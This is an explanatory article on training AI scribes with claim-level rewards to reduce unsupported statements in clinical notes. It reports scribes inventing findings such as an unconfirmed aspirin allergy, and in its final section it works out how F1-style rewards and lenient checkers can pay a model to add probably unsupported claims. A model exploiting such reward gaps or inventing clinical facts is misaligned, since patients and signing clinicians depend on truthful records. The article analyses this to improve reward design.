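# Claim-level rewards for training long-form text generators, and their effect on unsupported statements in clinical notes

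## What is an unsupported statement in a clinical note, and how can training reduce it?

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinician's note. The drafts read fluently, but some of them contain things that nobody said during the visit. Claim-level rewards are one proposed remedy. Developers split a generated text into claims (statements that each contain one separately checkable piece of information), compare each claim with evidence, and train the text generator to produce claims that the evidence supports. For a clinical note, the evidence is the transcript of the visit. The method also works for biographies or answers to general questions, where the evidence is web pages or retrieved passages.

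### From conversation to signed note

*ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026), a study of notes from Thai clinics, describes the usual design as a two-stage pipeline in which a speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript and a language model condenses the transcript into a note. The common format is the SOAP note, which has four parts: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (examination findings and test results), Assessment (the clinician's judgement of what is wrong) and Plan (treatment, tests, follow-up). The clinician then corrects and signs the draft, and later readers take it as a record of fact.

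Errors enter both when speech is transcribed and when the note is written. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, one cardiology clinic reports that its scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care. When Kalavantavanich and colleagues replaced human transcripts with the output of a speech recogniser, every model they compared wrote less complete and less well supported notes. Claim-level rewards affect only the writing stage. They cannot correct a misheard drug name, because the note's claims are checked against the transcript that contains the mistake.

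Before signing a note, the clinician must therefore find any statements the visit does not support and notice what is missing. It is uncertain how thoroughly clinicians do this. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, through a two-month pilot in 2024. In the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words. They left 143 of these notes exactly as the software had drafted them, though some may have needed no change.

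### Inventions, contradictions and omissions

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audits three commercial scribes and gives examples of each kind of error. In an example of an unsupported statement, the note from a consultation about chest pain lists a definite aspirin allergy, although the patient's answer to the allergy question is inaudible on the recording. This error is dangerous because a later clinician might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In an example of a contradiction, the patient reports inflamed knees and the examination finds swelling and redness, but the note lists both as denied. In an example of an omission, the clinician tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, but the note contains the resulting advice without a diagnosis.

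Contradictions, like inventions, are unsupported statements because the transcript does not back them. Both lower claim precision, the share of a note's claims that the evidence supports, which clinical papers call factual grounding. An omission leaves no sentence to check, but it lowers claim recall, the share of required claims that the note includes, which clinical papers call completeness. A generator can reach perfect precision by writing almost nothing, so training to reduce inventions has to track both precision and recall.

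### Why the transcript and not medical truth

A statement can be true but unsupported. If a scribe writes "no known allergies" after a visit in which nobody asked about them, the statement will be correct for many patients, but the clinician who signs the note will be vouching for an answer the patient never gave. A false statement can also have support. In simulated visits with planted interpreter mistakes, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that two products carried 11 and 12 of the 20 mistakes into the note. A transcript of the interpreter's words would support those statements, although they misreport what the patient or clinician said.

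The transcript is still the standard, mostly because it is available to the checker. Testing a note against medical truth would take the patient's full record and perhaps a second examination. Testing it against medical plausibility would do more harm than good, because it would pass plausible inventions, which a busy reader is most likely to miss.

Deciding what counts as support is harder. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that a literal standard penalizes ordinary clinical writing. In their example, a patient has burning pain after meals, has pain that wakes them at night, and has taken ibuprofen daily for six months. They argue that a working diagnosis of peptic ulcer belongs in the note even if the clinician never says it aloud. They had a language model judge notes from 100 visits twice. When told to flag anything not directly stated,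 it marked an average of 35.2% as hallucinated, the field's usual word for unsupported content. When told to accept reasonable inference and given medical reference material to consult, it marked 9.1%. Human annotators marked 10.4%.

The researchers work for a company that develops clinical documentation software, and two averages can agree even when the individual verdicts differ. Part of the argument is also open to objection, because a diagnosis may follow sensibly from the symptoms without being the one this clinician made, and the Assessment is supposed to contain the clinician's diagnosis. But the practical point still holds for training, where the chosen standard becomes part of the reward. A strict standard teaches a model to leave out useful interpretation, while a loose one lets it guess. Kalavantavanich and colleagues chose a strict rule, under which medical terms may replace lay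 language but inferred content counts as unsupported.

### How often the errors occur

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The low figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which is still among the largest hand counts. It covers 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, mostly with GPT-4, now an old model. Of the 50 doctors who took part, two checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinated. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) held relevant content that the note lacked. The doctors judged that 44% of the hallucinations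 could change diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

The 1.47% is an average across prompts whose results varied widely. One prompt design, which had the model list facts from the transcript before writing, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinated sentences. The pooled data also include clinician-written notes, which had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's notes. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the baseline prompts.

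In Taylor's study, physicians rated 356 draft notes from their own visits, usually within hours and from memory. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and at least one error that posed a serious risk if left uncorrected in 5.3%. The physicians were volunteers and early adopters, and nobody compared the drafts with a transcript.

The most recent count is by Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three products and had a language model search the resulting 565 notes for errors. A panel of two more models, instructed to reject any finding they defensibly could, cut the 5,898 candidate errors to 618. By that measure, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error, or 24.8% excluding invented names and dates that access to a patient record might have prevented. Clinicians who checked small samples upheld 32 of 33 surviving findings.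 They also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors, which suggests that the panel undercounts.

Much of the gap between one note in three and 1.47% arises because the first figure is a share of notes and the second is a share of sentences. The notes that Asgari and colleagues examined averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence had a 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the rest, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucinated sentence. The close match with one in three is partly luck, because real errors cluster and Fox and colleagues also count omissions.

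Differences in how strict the reviewer is are harder to deal with. Fox and colleagues gave one model the same 1,295 candidate errors under two instructions. It confirmed 9.3% when told to refute them and 79.0% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before sign-off. Under the second instruction, 96.5% of the sampled notes had at least one confirmed error. The rates in this literature therefore mean little unless the reviewer's instruction is known, and the same is true of any reward computed by a model checker.

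### What imitation teaches

The standard way to adapt a language model to note-writing is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of a transcript and a good reference note, then adjust the model's parameters so that each next word of the reference becomes more probable. Training minimises

loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the transcript, yₜ is the t-th word of the reference note, and π is the probability that the model gives to that word after the words before it. (Models work with fragments of words, which changes nothing here.) A model learns a great deal this way: the four-part layout, the abbreviations, the usual length, the sort of detail that clinicians keep.

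This training does not directly teach the model to avoid invention, because the only note in the formula is the reference. The model never writes its own note during training, so the loss never penalizes a sentence it invented. The loss also does not weigh words by their consequences. Preferring "left" to "right" before "knee" can add no more to the loss than preferring "states" to "reports". When a reference note contains something from the patient's chart, or from an examination that the clinician carried out in silence, training pushes the model to produce a detail that the transcript does not support.

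The results of Kalavantavanich and colleagues fit this account. They fine-tuned Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, on 300 real Thai consultations and had a language model judge the notes. On the 50 test visits, completeness rose from 38.4% to 46.6%, but factual grounding fell from 84.7% to 75.1%. All six combinations of training data and prompt that they tried reduced grounding on both of their test sets. Other language models had written the reference notes from the transcripts, so information found only in the chart is unlikely to explain the drop. Fuller notes have more room for errors, which may explain part of it.

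### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores for text that the model itself writes. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible note for a given transcript. Sampling means drawing notes from the policy with some randomness, so one transcript yields several different drafts. A reward is a finished draft's numerical score, and the draft's advantage is its reward minus the average it is compared with. Training makes drafts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

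Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict that average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead samples several drafts for the same transcript and uses their mean reward, so it needs no critic. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, sampled three notes per conversation. If the three notes receive rewards of 6, 7 and 8, their advantages are −1, 0 and +1, and the update makes the policy less likely to produce the lowest-scoring note and more likely to produce the highest-scoring one.

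If one of the three drafts contains the unconfirmed aspirin allergy and the reward penalizes it, that draft scores lower than the other two and training makes it less probable. But if all three drafts contain the false allergy, they all lose the same amount, so the comparison cancels the penalty and the policy learns nothing about allergies from that visit. In this basic form, one advantage also applies to the whole draft, so training can reinforce an invented sentence because the rest of the note is excellent.

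A policy that chases a reward can also drift into odd text that happens to score well. The usual restraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the pull. A draft that the new policy finds much more probable than the old one did must earn enough extra reward to pay for the difference. With β too small the restraint is nominal, and with β too large the model barely changes. The penalty knows nothing of truth, so it protects the starting model's bad habits along with its fluency. Not every training run includes one: the objective that Jhaveri and colleagues print has no KL term.

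### Why not reward word overlap, or a grade for the whole note?

The result of this training depends on the reward. An obvious candidate is ROUGE, a family of scores that measure how many words or word sequences a text shares with a reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If the reference is "patient denies chest pain", the false statement "patient reports chest pain" scores 0.75 because it shares three of its four words. The correct statement "no thoracic discomfort" scores zero because it shares none.

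Kalavantavanich and colleagues tried ROUGE-L as a GRPO reward. Compared with the starting model, grounding rose slightly, from 84.7% to 86.8%, but completeness fell from 38.4% to 33.9%, so the notes left out more without inventing more. ROUGE-L scores can also fall when grounding improves by other means. On the same test visits, a better prompt for GPT-5.4 raised grounding from 90.5% to 95.2% but lowered its ROUGE-L score against physicians' notes.

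Having a person or a model grade the whole note avoids the fixation on wording, but it lets good organisation offset false content. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes on the PDQI-9, a standard rating scale for clinical documents. The AI notes scored higher overall (37.06 against 34.6 out of 40) but lower on accuracy. The sample is tiny, but Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, report a similar pattern, with overall quality comparable to physicians' notes but more hallucination. Taylor's scoring formula shows the effect of averaging. A draft whose only fault is a false diagnosis of diabetes, rated 4 out of 5 for risk by a physician, still earns 3.2 points out of 4. Nineteen drafts in that pilot contained an error of serious risk, and only 11 scored below 3.

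Whole-note grades are also noisy. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two ratings of the same 220 emergency-department notes correlated at 0.07. GRPO depends on ranking a few similar drafts of one visit, and a grader that inconsistent would rank them nearly at random. The usual approach is to train a separate reward model on people's preferences between whole texts, but Jhaveri and colleagues object that this is expensive and that expert preferences on long medical notes are scarce. Such a model would also share a problem with single grades, because a preference between two notes does not identify the sentence that decided it, as verdicts on separate claims would if the checker is right.

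## How is a text split into claims, and how is each claim checked?

Developers split a text into claims and check them in five steps. They extract the claims, reword each one so that it can stand alone, find relevant evidence, decide whether the evidence supports the claim, and count the verdicts. Even a single line from a note can show what can go wrong. Suppose a patient says "I stopped the lisinopril two weeks ago because of a cough", nobody mentions chest pain during the visit, and the draft note reads "Discontinued lisinopril 2 weeks ago for ACE-inhibitor cough; denies chest pain." Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, one of a class of blood-pressure drugs that can cause a dry cough.

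### The five steps on one sentence

The extractor is usually a language model with a prompt and a few examples. From this line it might produce five claims:

1. The patient stopped taking lisinopril.
2. The patient stopped lisinopril two weeks before the visit.
3. The patient stopped lisinopril because of a cough.
4. Lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, caused the cough.
5. The patient denies having chest pain.

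The claims in the list have also been through the second step, which researchers call decontextualisation. This step adds the context needed to check each claim on its own. The original line has no subject, and "2 weeks ago" can't be converted to a date without the date of the visit. A checker that receives only "stopped two weeks ago" does not have enough information to identify who stopped what.

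Finding evidence is the easy step for a clinical note, because the checker can usually read the whole transcript. For a biography or a general answer, the checker has to search for evidence, and a failed search makes a true claim look unsupported.

The checker decides whether the evidence entails each claim, that is, whether the claim follows if the evidence is true. Claims 1 to 3 follow from the patient's words. Claim 5 does not, since the patient never answered a question about chest pain. Whether claim 4 follows depends on how much inference the checker allows. Claim precision is therefore 3/5 (60%) under a strict rule and 4/5 (80%) under a rule that accepts claim 4.

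A bad split can distort this number before any checking starts. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a false claim about Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter rewrites the claim with a true date of birth, the checker passes it and the text gets credit for a fact it got wrong. In the lisinopril line, a splitter that shortened "ACE-inhibitor cough" to "cough" would delete claim 4, and strict precision would rise from 60% to 75% although the note had not changed.

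Huang scores a split on three properties. Completeness is the probability that the claims together entail the original text, and correctness is the share of claims that the original text entails. Semantic entropy measures how varied the claims are, so it falls when claims repeat one another. A splitter that returns the original sentence unchanged does well on completeness and correctness but scores zero on semantic entropy.

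### From FActScore to VeriScore

Researchers first developed the procedure for open-domain text. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trace it through three methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into claims, called atomic facts, and reports the share that the evidence supports.

FActScore's extraction method was specific to biographies, and it tends to split text too finely. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) ran several splitters on the same material and found that FActScore's claims covered the text well but overlapped heavily. Some were trivial, such as the claim that 12 February 2025 is a date.

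SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to other subjects and added two stages after extraction. One replaces vague references in each claim, such as changing "he" to a name. The other removes claims irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues objected that the relevance filter also removes many verifiable claims and that the rewriting adds computation.

VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims, whereas earlier methods treated every atomic claim as verifiable, even opinions and advice. It also shows the extractor the three sentences before and the one sentence after the sentence being processed, so the extractor can write self-contained claims without a separate rewriting stage. But Amatya and colleagues point out that VeriScore still credits supported claims that are irrelevant to the prompt.

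Counting is simple for precision. If the evidence supports S of a text's T claims, precision is S/T. Recall is harder, because an open-ended prompt comes with no list of facts that the answer must contain. The usual substitute fixes a number K of supported claims that counts as enough:

recall = min(1, S/K)

With K = 20, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 has a precision and a recall of 0.75. A longer answer with 20 supported claims out of 40 has a precision of 0.5 but a recall of 1. This formula rewards the number of supported claims, regardless of which facts they state, so it would be a poor measure for a clinical note, where leaving out a drug allergy matters more than leaving out a patient's commute.

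### DocLens: checking in both directions

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DocLens*, use a note written by a person as the list of what should appear. Their method compares three texts: the dialogue, the generated note and this human reference. GPT-4 splits both notes into claims, and a checker then tests entailment in both directions:

claim recall = reference claims that the generated note entails ÷ all reference claims

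claim precision = generated claims that the reference note entails ÷ all generated claims

They call the first completeness and the second conciseness, because a generated claim passes only if it is accurate and important enough to appear in the reference. A detail the patient mentioned still counts against the generated note if the reference's writer left it out. This is stricter than the usual measure of claim precision in clinical papers, which checks claims against the transcript.

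Only a separate citation check uses the dialogue. The generator must add the numbers of the supporting dialogue turns after each sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences entailed by their cited turns. Citation precision is the share of citations that meet two conditions. The sentence's cited turns must together support it, and the citation must either support the sentence alone or be necessary for the others to support it. If a sentence cites turns 21, 22 and 23 and turn 23 is irrelevant, the citation to turn 23 fails.

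Jhaveri and colleagues turned this evaluation method into a clinical reward by removing the human note. They use GPT-4o to extract a list of claims from the dialogue once, store the list, and then extract claims from every note the policy writes. Recall is the share of the dialogue's claims that the note entails, and precision is the share of the note's claims that the dialogue entails. The lisinopril remark would give three dialogue claims (she stopped the drug, she stopped it two weeks ago, and a cough was the reason). The draft line covers all three, so its recall is 100%, although its strict precision is 60%.

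The change makes training possible without reference notes, and it measures whether the visit itself supports the generated note. But a human-written note also reflects a person's judgment about which parts of the conversation are important enough to record, and that selection now depends on GPT-4o.

Jhaveri and colleagues also describe precision inconsistently. Their formula checks the note's claims against the dialogue, but their printed algorithm checks them against the stored list. If GPT-4o had left "two weeks ago" off the list, that correct claim would pass under the formula and fail under the algorithm.

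The reported agreement with clinicians supports only part of this process. Xie and colleagues recruited five medical experts, all researchers in biomedical machine learning. Three experts at a time saw a reference note, its claims and two generated notes, and judged how many of the claims each generated note covered. For the physical examination, GPT-4's claim recall had a rank correlation of 0.787 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.326 for ROUGE-L recall. For the Assessment and Plan, the correlations were 0.732 and −0.389.

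The experts saw only pairs of notes that the two metrics ranked in opposite orders, which was 524 of 2,460 pairs for the examination and 635 for the Assessment and Plan. The correlations show that claim recall is clearly the more reliable metric when the two conflict, but not how well it tracks expert opinion in general. The study tested only completeness, because its designers considered omissions more serious and harder to spot than inventions. The half of the score that penalises unsupported statements was therefore never tested against experts, and neither was the dialogue-based version that Jhaveri and colleagues built from it.

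### Does "ACE-inhibitor cough" count as supported?

A strict checker rejects claim 4. The patient said she stopped her tablets because of a cough, which suggests that she blamed the drug, but she could have caught a cold and decided to stop them until it passed. The difference matters because a later prescriber who reads "ACE-inhibitor cough" may avoid the whole class of drugs. Under the strict rule that Kalavantavanich and colleagues chose, "ACE inhibitor" would presumably pass as a medical term for lisinopril, but the statement that the drug caused the cough would fail.

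*Beyond Literal Summarization* takes the opposite view. It sorts claims into five tiers: direct statements, paraphrases (including brand names for generic drugs), clinical inferences, baseless speculation, and contradictions. The first three count as supported. A cough in a patient who takes an ACE inhibitor is a well-known pattern, so claim 4 would very likely count as a clinical inference.

The more lenient of the experiment's two model judges first searched all of the visit's facts for a direct mention of the claim or a synonym. It then checked whether the claim was a reasonable inference or a standard summary, and flagged it only if both checks failed. The judge could also use lists of equivalent drug names and entries from SNOMED CT and ICD-10, standard vocabularies of clinical terms and diagnoses.

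The strict judge flagged 35.2% of claims and the lenient judge flagged 9.1%, but the judges differed in several ways at once, so the drop does not isolate the effect of allowing inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization* includes a table of sample verdicts in which ten claims move from flagged to supported. Five are inferences, and the other five are paraphrases or drug names, such as "nausea without emesis" for nausea with no vomiting, and lisinopril for Zestril, its brand name. Hardly anyone would defend a rule that rejects paraphrases and equivalent drug names, so the strict judge is a weak baseline. The paper does not report how much of the drop across all 100 visits comes from inference alone.

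The appendix prints one full transcript beside its generated note, so a reader can check one against the other. The patient says he smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, but he never says how much he smoked. The doctor asks him to come back in four weeks, and the note adds a reassessment in four to eight weeks. Both statements should fail even under the lenient rule, which still rejects specific doses, frequencies and durations that have no counterpart in the visit.

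More telling are the claims that the lenient judge accepted:

- The note describes the patient as "Alert, in no acute distress". The rule allows such a phrase when the vital signs are normal, but the transcript reports no vital signs.
- The note plans a referral to a gastroenterologist if symptoms persist. The judge passed this because guidelines recommend it, although the doctor never proposed it.
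- The note lists peptic ulcer disease as a diagnosis, without "likely" or "suspected". The doctor had only ordered a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers and said that they would go from there.

The researchers also say that leniency does not make the judges miss real fabrications, because both judges flagged the table's two examples: a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither statement appears in the printed note.

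Their argument is convincing for vocabulary. It is partly convincing for a diagnosis that the clinician's questions and orders plainly imply, provided that the note keeps the uncertainty. It fails for examination findings and plans, because they record what somebody observed or decided, which medical knowledge can't supply. "ACE-inhibitor cough" falls between these cases. If the inference is right, a strict rule only makes the clinician type a few more words, but a lenient rule can put a wrong diagnosis into the record under the clinician's signature. The better training target is therefore probably "stopped lisinopril because of a cough", leaving the cause to the clinician who signs the note.

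### How claim size changes the verdict

The five-claim split is one choice among several. The table applies the same two rules to coarser and finer splits of the lisinopril line.

| Split | Claims | Strict precision | Precision if inference counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole line as one claim | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Divided at the semicolon | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| The five claims above | 5 | 60% | 80% |
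| The same five, plus "the patient used to take lisinopril" and "the patient had a cough" | 7 | 71% | 86% |

The note is the same in every row. A large claim fails the check if any part of it is unsupported, and small, trivial claims make the errors a smaller share of the total. Two claim precisions are therefore comparable only if the same splitter produced the claims.

The table assumes that the checker always notices the unsupported part of a claim. Real checkers often miss it, so a coarse split can hide errors. Xie and colleagues found that Mistral, a small open model, tended to treat partial support as full support. In one case, it passed the claim that a heart murmur was "unchanged" even though the generated note mentioned the murmur without that word.

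Magomere and colleagues report that DyDecomp, a method that learns when to split a text, produced only 1.66 claims per input on average. On long chatbot answers, the pipeline correctly classified 93.69% of the supported answers but only 8.02% of the unsupported ones.

To fix this, they train the splitter to suit the checker. An 8-billion-parameter model first learns from splits written by a much larger model. For each sentence, it finds the verifiable part, makes that part self-contained, identifies relations such as cause or negation, and then writes the claims. The relations matter in sentences like the lisinopril example, where "stopped lisinopril" and "had a cough" can both be true while the link between them is false.

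GRPO then improves the splitter with a reward that has three parts: correct formatting, a language model's rating of each claim against a checklist, and the success of the checker. The checker assigns each claim a probability of being supported, and the third part is

1 − (p − ℓ)²

where p is the geometric mean of those probabilities, and ℓ is 1 if the known label of the original sentence is "supported" and 0 if it is not. Suppose an unsupported sentence yields two claims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The geometric mean is 0.6, so the splitter earns 0.64. A split that isolated the false part and pushed its probability down to 0.1 would lower the mean to 0.3 and earn 0.91.

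The trained splitter averaged a macro-F1 of 71.75% across six test settings. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts, so a checker cannot do well by always giving the more common answer. The same model with only a prompt scored 69.17%, while VeriScore's prompt scored 69.76% and FActScore's prompt scored 65.51%. FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.92 claims per input, compared with 8.14 for the trained splitter. Some of the figures for the VeriScore and FActScore prompts come from another team's runs.

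The trained splitter's gain over the prompt alone comes entirely from the four settings that use biographies, which were also the subject of its reinforcement learning data. In the other two settings, general-knowledge answers and long chatbot responses, its macro-F1 was slightly lower than the prompt's.

The splitter produced coarser claims when it was rewarded for the checker's success without the checklist or the initial lessons from the larger model. On one set of biographies, the average number of claims fell from 2.00 to 1.49 and macro-F1 rose from 67.46% to 72.71%, so the splitter had learned the claim size that suited this checker on that kind of text. On the general-knowledge answers, the average fell from 5.05 to 3.40 and macro-F1 dropped from 68.57% to 64.94%. Magomere and colleagues did not test clinical notes, so the best claim size for a medical transcript remains unknown.

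### Three kinds of checker

The choice of checker has to account for how many claims it will check. Jhaveri and colleagues had about 800 training conversations and sampled three notes for each. Their longer run went through the data three times, so about 7,200 notes had to be split and checked. Assuming a plausible 30 claims per note, measuring precision alone would take about 216,000 verdicts.

The most flexible checker is a large language model with a prompt. A developer can change its rule by editing a sentence in the prompt, and one request can cover all the claims in a note. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4 on MedNLI, a collection of medical sentence pairs labeled for whether one follows from the other. With the prompt style they adopted, it was right 91.8% of the time.

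Claims from actual notes were harder to check. Xie and colleagues picked 100 such claims on which automatic checkers disagreed, and GPT-4 matched a human annotator on 66 of them. It matched on only 48 when the prompt did not ask for an explanation and a structured answer. The model dates from 2023, and current ones should do better. Xie and colleagues call GPT-4 costly and inefficient for checking claims, and concede that it may favour its own text.

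A small entailment model takes a piece of evidence and a claim and returns a verdict or a probability. Developers can run it on their own hardware, which keeps patient data in house. TRUE, the entailment model that Xie and colleagues tried, scored 81.9% on MedNLI and matched the human annotator on 58 of the 100 disputed claims. It was weakest on the Assessment and Plan. On pairs of notes that it and GPT-4 ranked differently, its recall scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.251, compared with 0.522 for GPT-4.

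Such conflicts were rare, though. TRUE and GPT-4 ranked two notes in opposite order in 6% of pairs for the physical examination and 11% for the Assessment and Plan. This is encouraging for a reward that only has to rank drafts, but those pairs came from systems of very different quality, and several drafts from one policy are harder to rank.

MiniCheck is a newer family of small models built specifically to check claims against documents. Magomere and colleagues chose its 7-billion-parameter version for their reward because it has leading results on fact-checking benchmarks and needs little computing power. It also outputs probabilities, which allow finer rewards than a yes or no. But those benchmark results may not carry over to medical conversations. For example, the small checker that Huang trained to assess splits was 99.14% accurate on the kind of data it was trained for, but 71.95%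 accurate on MultiNLI, a general entailment test. An off-the-shelf small model scored 93.98% on MultiNLI.

A third option is to train a scorer on clinical notes with known mistakes. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, started with 1,272 conversations, nearly all synthetic, each paired with the Assessment and Plan from a good note. They had Gemini Pro 1.5 write three types of errors: details that contradict the conversation, invented content, and vague wording. They swapped these into the notes and deleted other passages to create omissions. They also paraphrased some correct sentences so that the notes would vary in wording as well as accuracy.

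An 8-billion-parameter model was then trained to label every step as correct or incorrect. A step is a problem heading or a sentence, with extra steps for the completeness of each problem and of the whole note. In one pass over the note, the model gives the probability that each step is correct, and multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole note. Because it needs only one pass and no claim extraction, this method probably takes the least compute of the three. In one example, the model gave a probability of 0.0067 to a sentence with invented treatments for a strained neck.

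Wang and colleagues tested the scorer on choosing between notes. It picked the clean note over versions with planted errors in 79 of 80 cases (98.8%), compared with 75 for Gemini Pro 1.5. It picked the note that physicians preferred out of three in 45 of 80 cases (56.2%), compared with 40 for Gemini and about 27 expected from guessing. The first test is easy because its faulty notes were made in the same way as those in the training data, which averaged almost five errors each. The second result is somewhat inflated because the researchers selected the version of the scorer that did best on those same 80 cases. They do not report how often the scorer judges a single sentence correctly, which a claim-level reward would depend on.

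The scored unit is also larger than a claim, so the lisinopril line would receive a single probability for three supported statements, one disputed and one invented. A low score would not show which part was wrong. Whether "ACE-inhibitor cough" passes would depend on the errors in the scorer's training data, and a developer who disagreed with the result would have to build new examples and retrain the scorer.

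## How do verdicts on claims become a reward?

A checker returns one verdict per claim, but GRPO uses a single reward for each draft. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's chance of passing is above a threshold, which is set by the formula that combines the verdicts. Depending on the formula, the same verdicts can train a model to omit doubtful claims or include them.

### The main formulas

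The simplest reward is claim precision, S/T for S supported claims out of T. Since precision alone favours very short texts, developers usually add something that rewards content. Jhaveri and colleagues use claim F1:

reward = 10 × 2PR / (P + R)

where P is claim precision and R is claim recall. This harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values, so a high precision makes up for only part of a low recall. The factor of 10 stretches the scale and does not change which draft scores best.

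Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on open-ended questions with a three-term reward that does without recall. Amatya and colleagues call the method FactGRPO:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W

The first term is nearly precision. The second rewards detail, with each further supported claim adding a little less. The third is meant to keep answers relevant. In it, W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The main model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so winning the judge's comparison adds about as much reward as ten percentage points of precision. Amatya and colleagues point out that, even without the detail term, longer texts get a higher reward at equal precision. At a precision of 0.9, a text with ten claims scores 0.82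 and one with forty scores 0.88.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, add up the claims instead of averaging them:

reward = Σ (z − ε)

Here z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and ε is a fixed amount subtracted for each claim. With the paper's setting of ε = 0.6, a correct claim scores 0.4 and an incorrect one scores −0.6. The policy writes a list of claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and a later prompt turns the list into prose. A list that fails automated checks of its format, relevance, verifiability or consistency with the model's reasoning scores −1 as a whole. As printed, the formula can score a malformed list above an honest attempt at a hard question, because a well-formed list with 9 correct claims out of 20 scores −3.

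Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build a checklist before training starts. They sample eight answers to each question from the base model, split them into claims, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the supported ones, minus duplicates and trivia. During training, a model marks each checklist item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two rewards follow:

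checklist recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

checklist precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

The first two rewards cover only claims on the checklist, so a third reward, for truthfulness, averages a score over all the claims in the answer. A small model that Li and colleagues trained on the supported and refuted claims produces this score without any search. Their best version gives truthfulness a weight of 1/2 and the other two rewards 1/4 each, and adds small terms for general quality, format and length.

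Jhaveri and colleagues' stored list of dialogue claims is also a checklist, but it comes from the visit. This matters for clinical notes because a checklist drawn from a model's own answers cannot include a fact the model never mentions, so it could not teach the model to record a type of finding it always leaves out.

### When does one more claim pay?

Suppose the policy could add one claim to a text, and the checker would pass that claim with probability p. At the break-even value of p, adding the claim leaves the expected reward unchanged. The papers do not report these break-even values, but they can be derived from the formulas.

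If the reward is precision, a text with S supported claims out of T scores S/T. Adding a claim that has probability p of being supported makes the expected score (S + p)/(T + 1). This is higher than S/T only when p is greater than S/T, meaning the new claim is more likely to be supported than the text's average claim.

For F1, assume that each supported claim covers exactly one new reference claim. With N reference claims, recall is S/N, and F1 simplifies to 2S/(T + N). After the addition it averages 2(S + p)/(T + N + 1), which is higher when

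p > S/(T + N) = F1/2

The table shows the same comparison for a note that has 27 of its 30 claims supported and is scored against 39 reference claims. Its precision is 0.90, its recall 0.69 and its F1 0.78, close to the averages that Jhaveri and colleagues report after training.

| Reward | One more claim pays if p is above | In this note |
|---|---|---|
| S/T | current precision | 0.90 |
| S/(T + 1), the first term of FactGRPO | S/(T + 1) | 0.87 |
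| Σ (z − ε) | ε | 0.60 |
| F1 | half the current F1 | 0.39 |

When the reward is F1, including a claim with a 40% chance of support raises the expected reward, even though the claim is probably unsupported. The possible gain in recall outweighs the probable loss in precision. The break-even probability is never above one half, because F1 cannot exceed 1, and it is lowest for weak models. At an F1 of 0.4, including a claim with a 21% chance of support would raise the expected reward.

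These values describe the average effect over many updates. GRPO samples some drafts with a given kind of claim and some without it, and that kind gradually becomes more common if it tends to raise the score. The policy never has to state a probability.

The F1 result also depends on the assumption about coverage. A supported claim that repeats something already in the note leaves recall unchanged, so its break-even chance of support is roughly the current precision. A claim that covers two reference claims needs an even lower chance of support to break even than the table shows.

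Checker errors also affect the reward, because p is the chance that a claim passes, whether or not the evidence supports it. Suppose a checker passes 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. A claim with a 20% chance of being supported then passes 42% of the time, so adding it to this note raises the expected reward.
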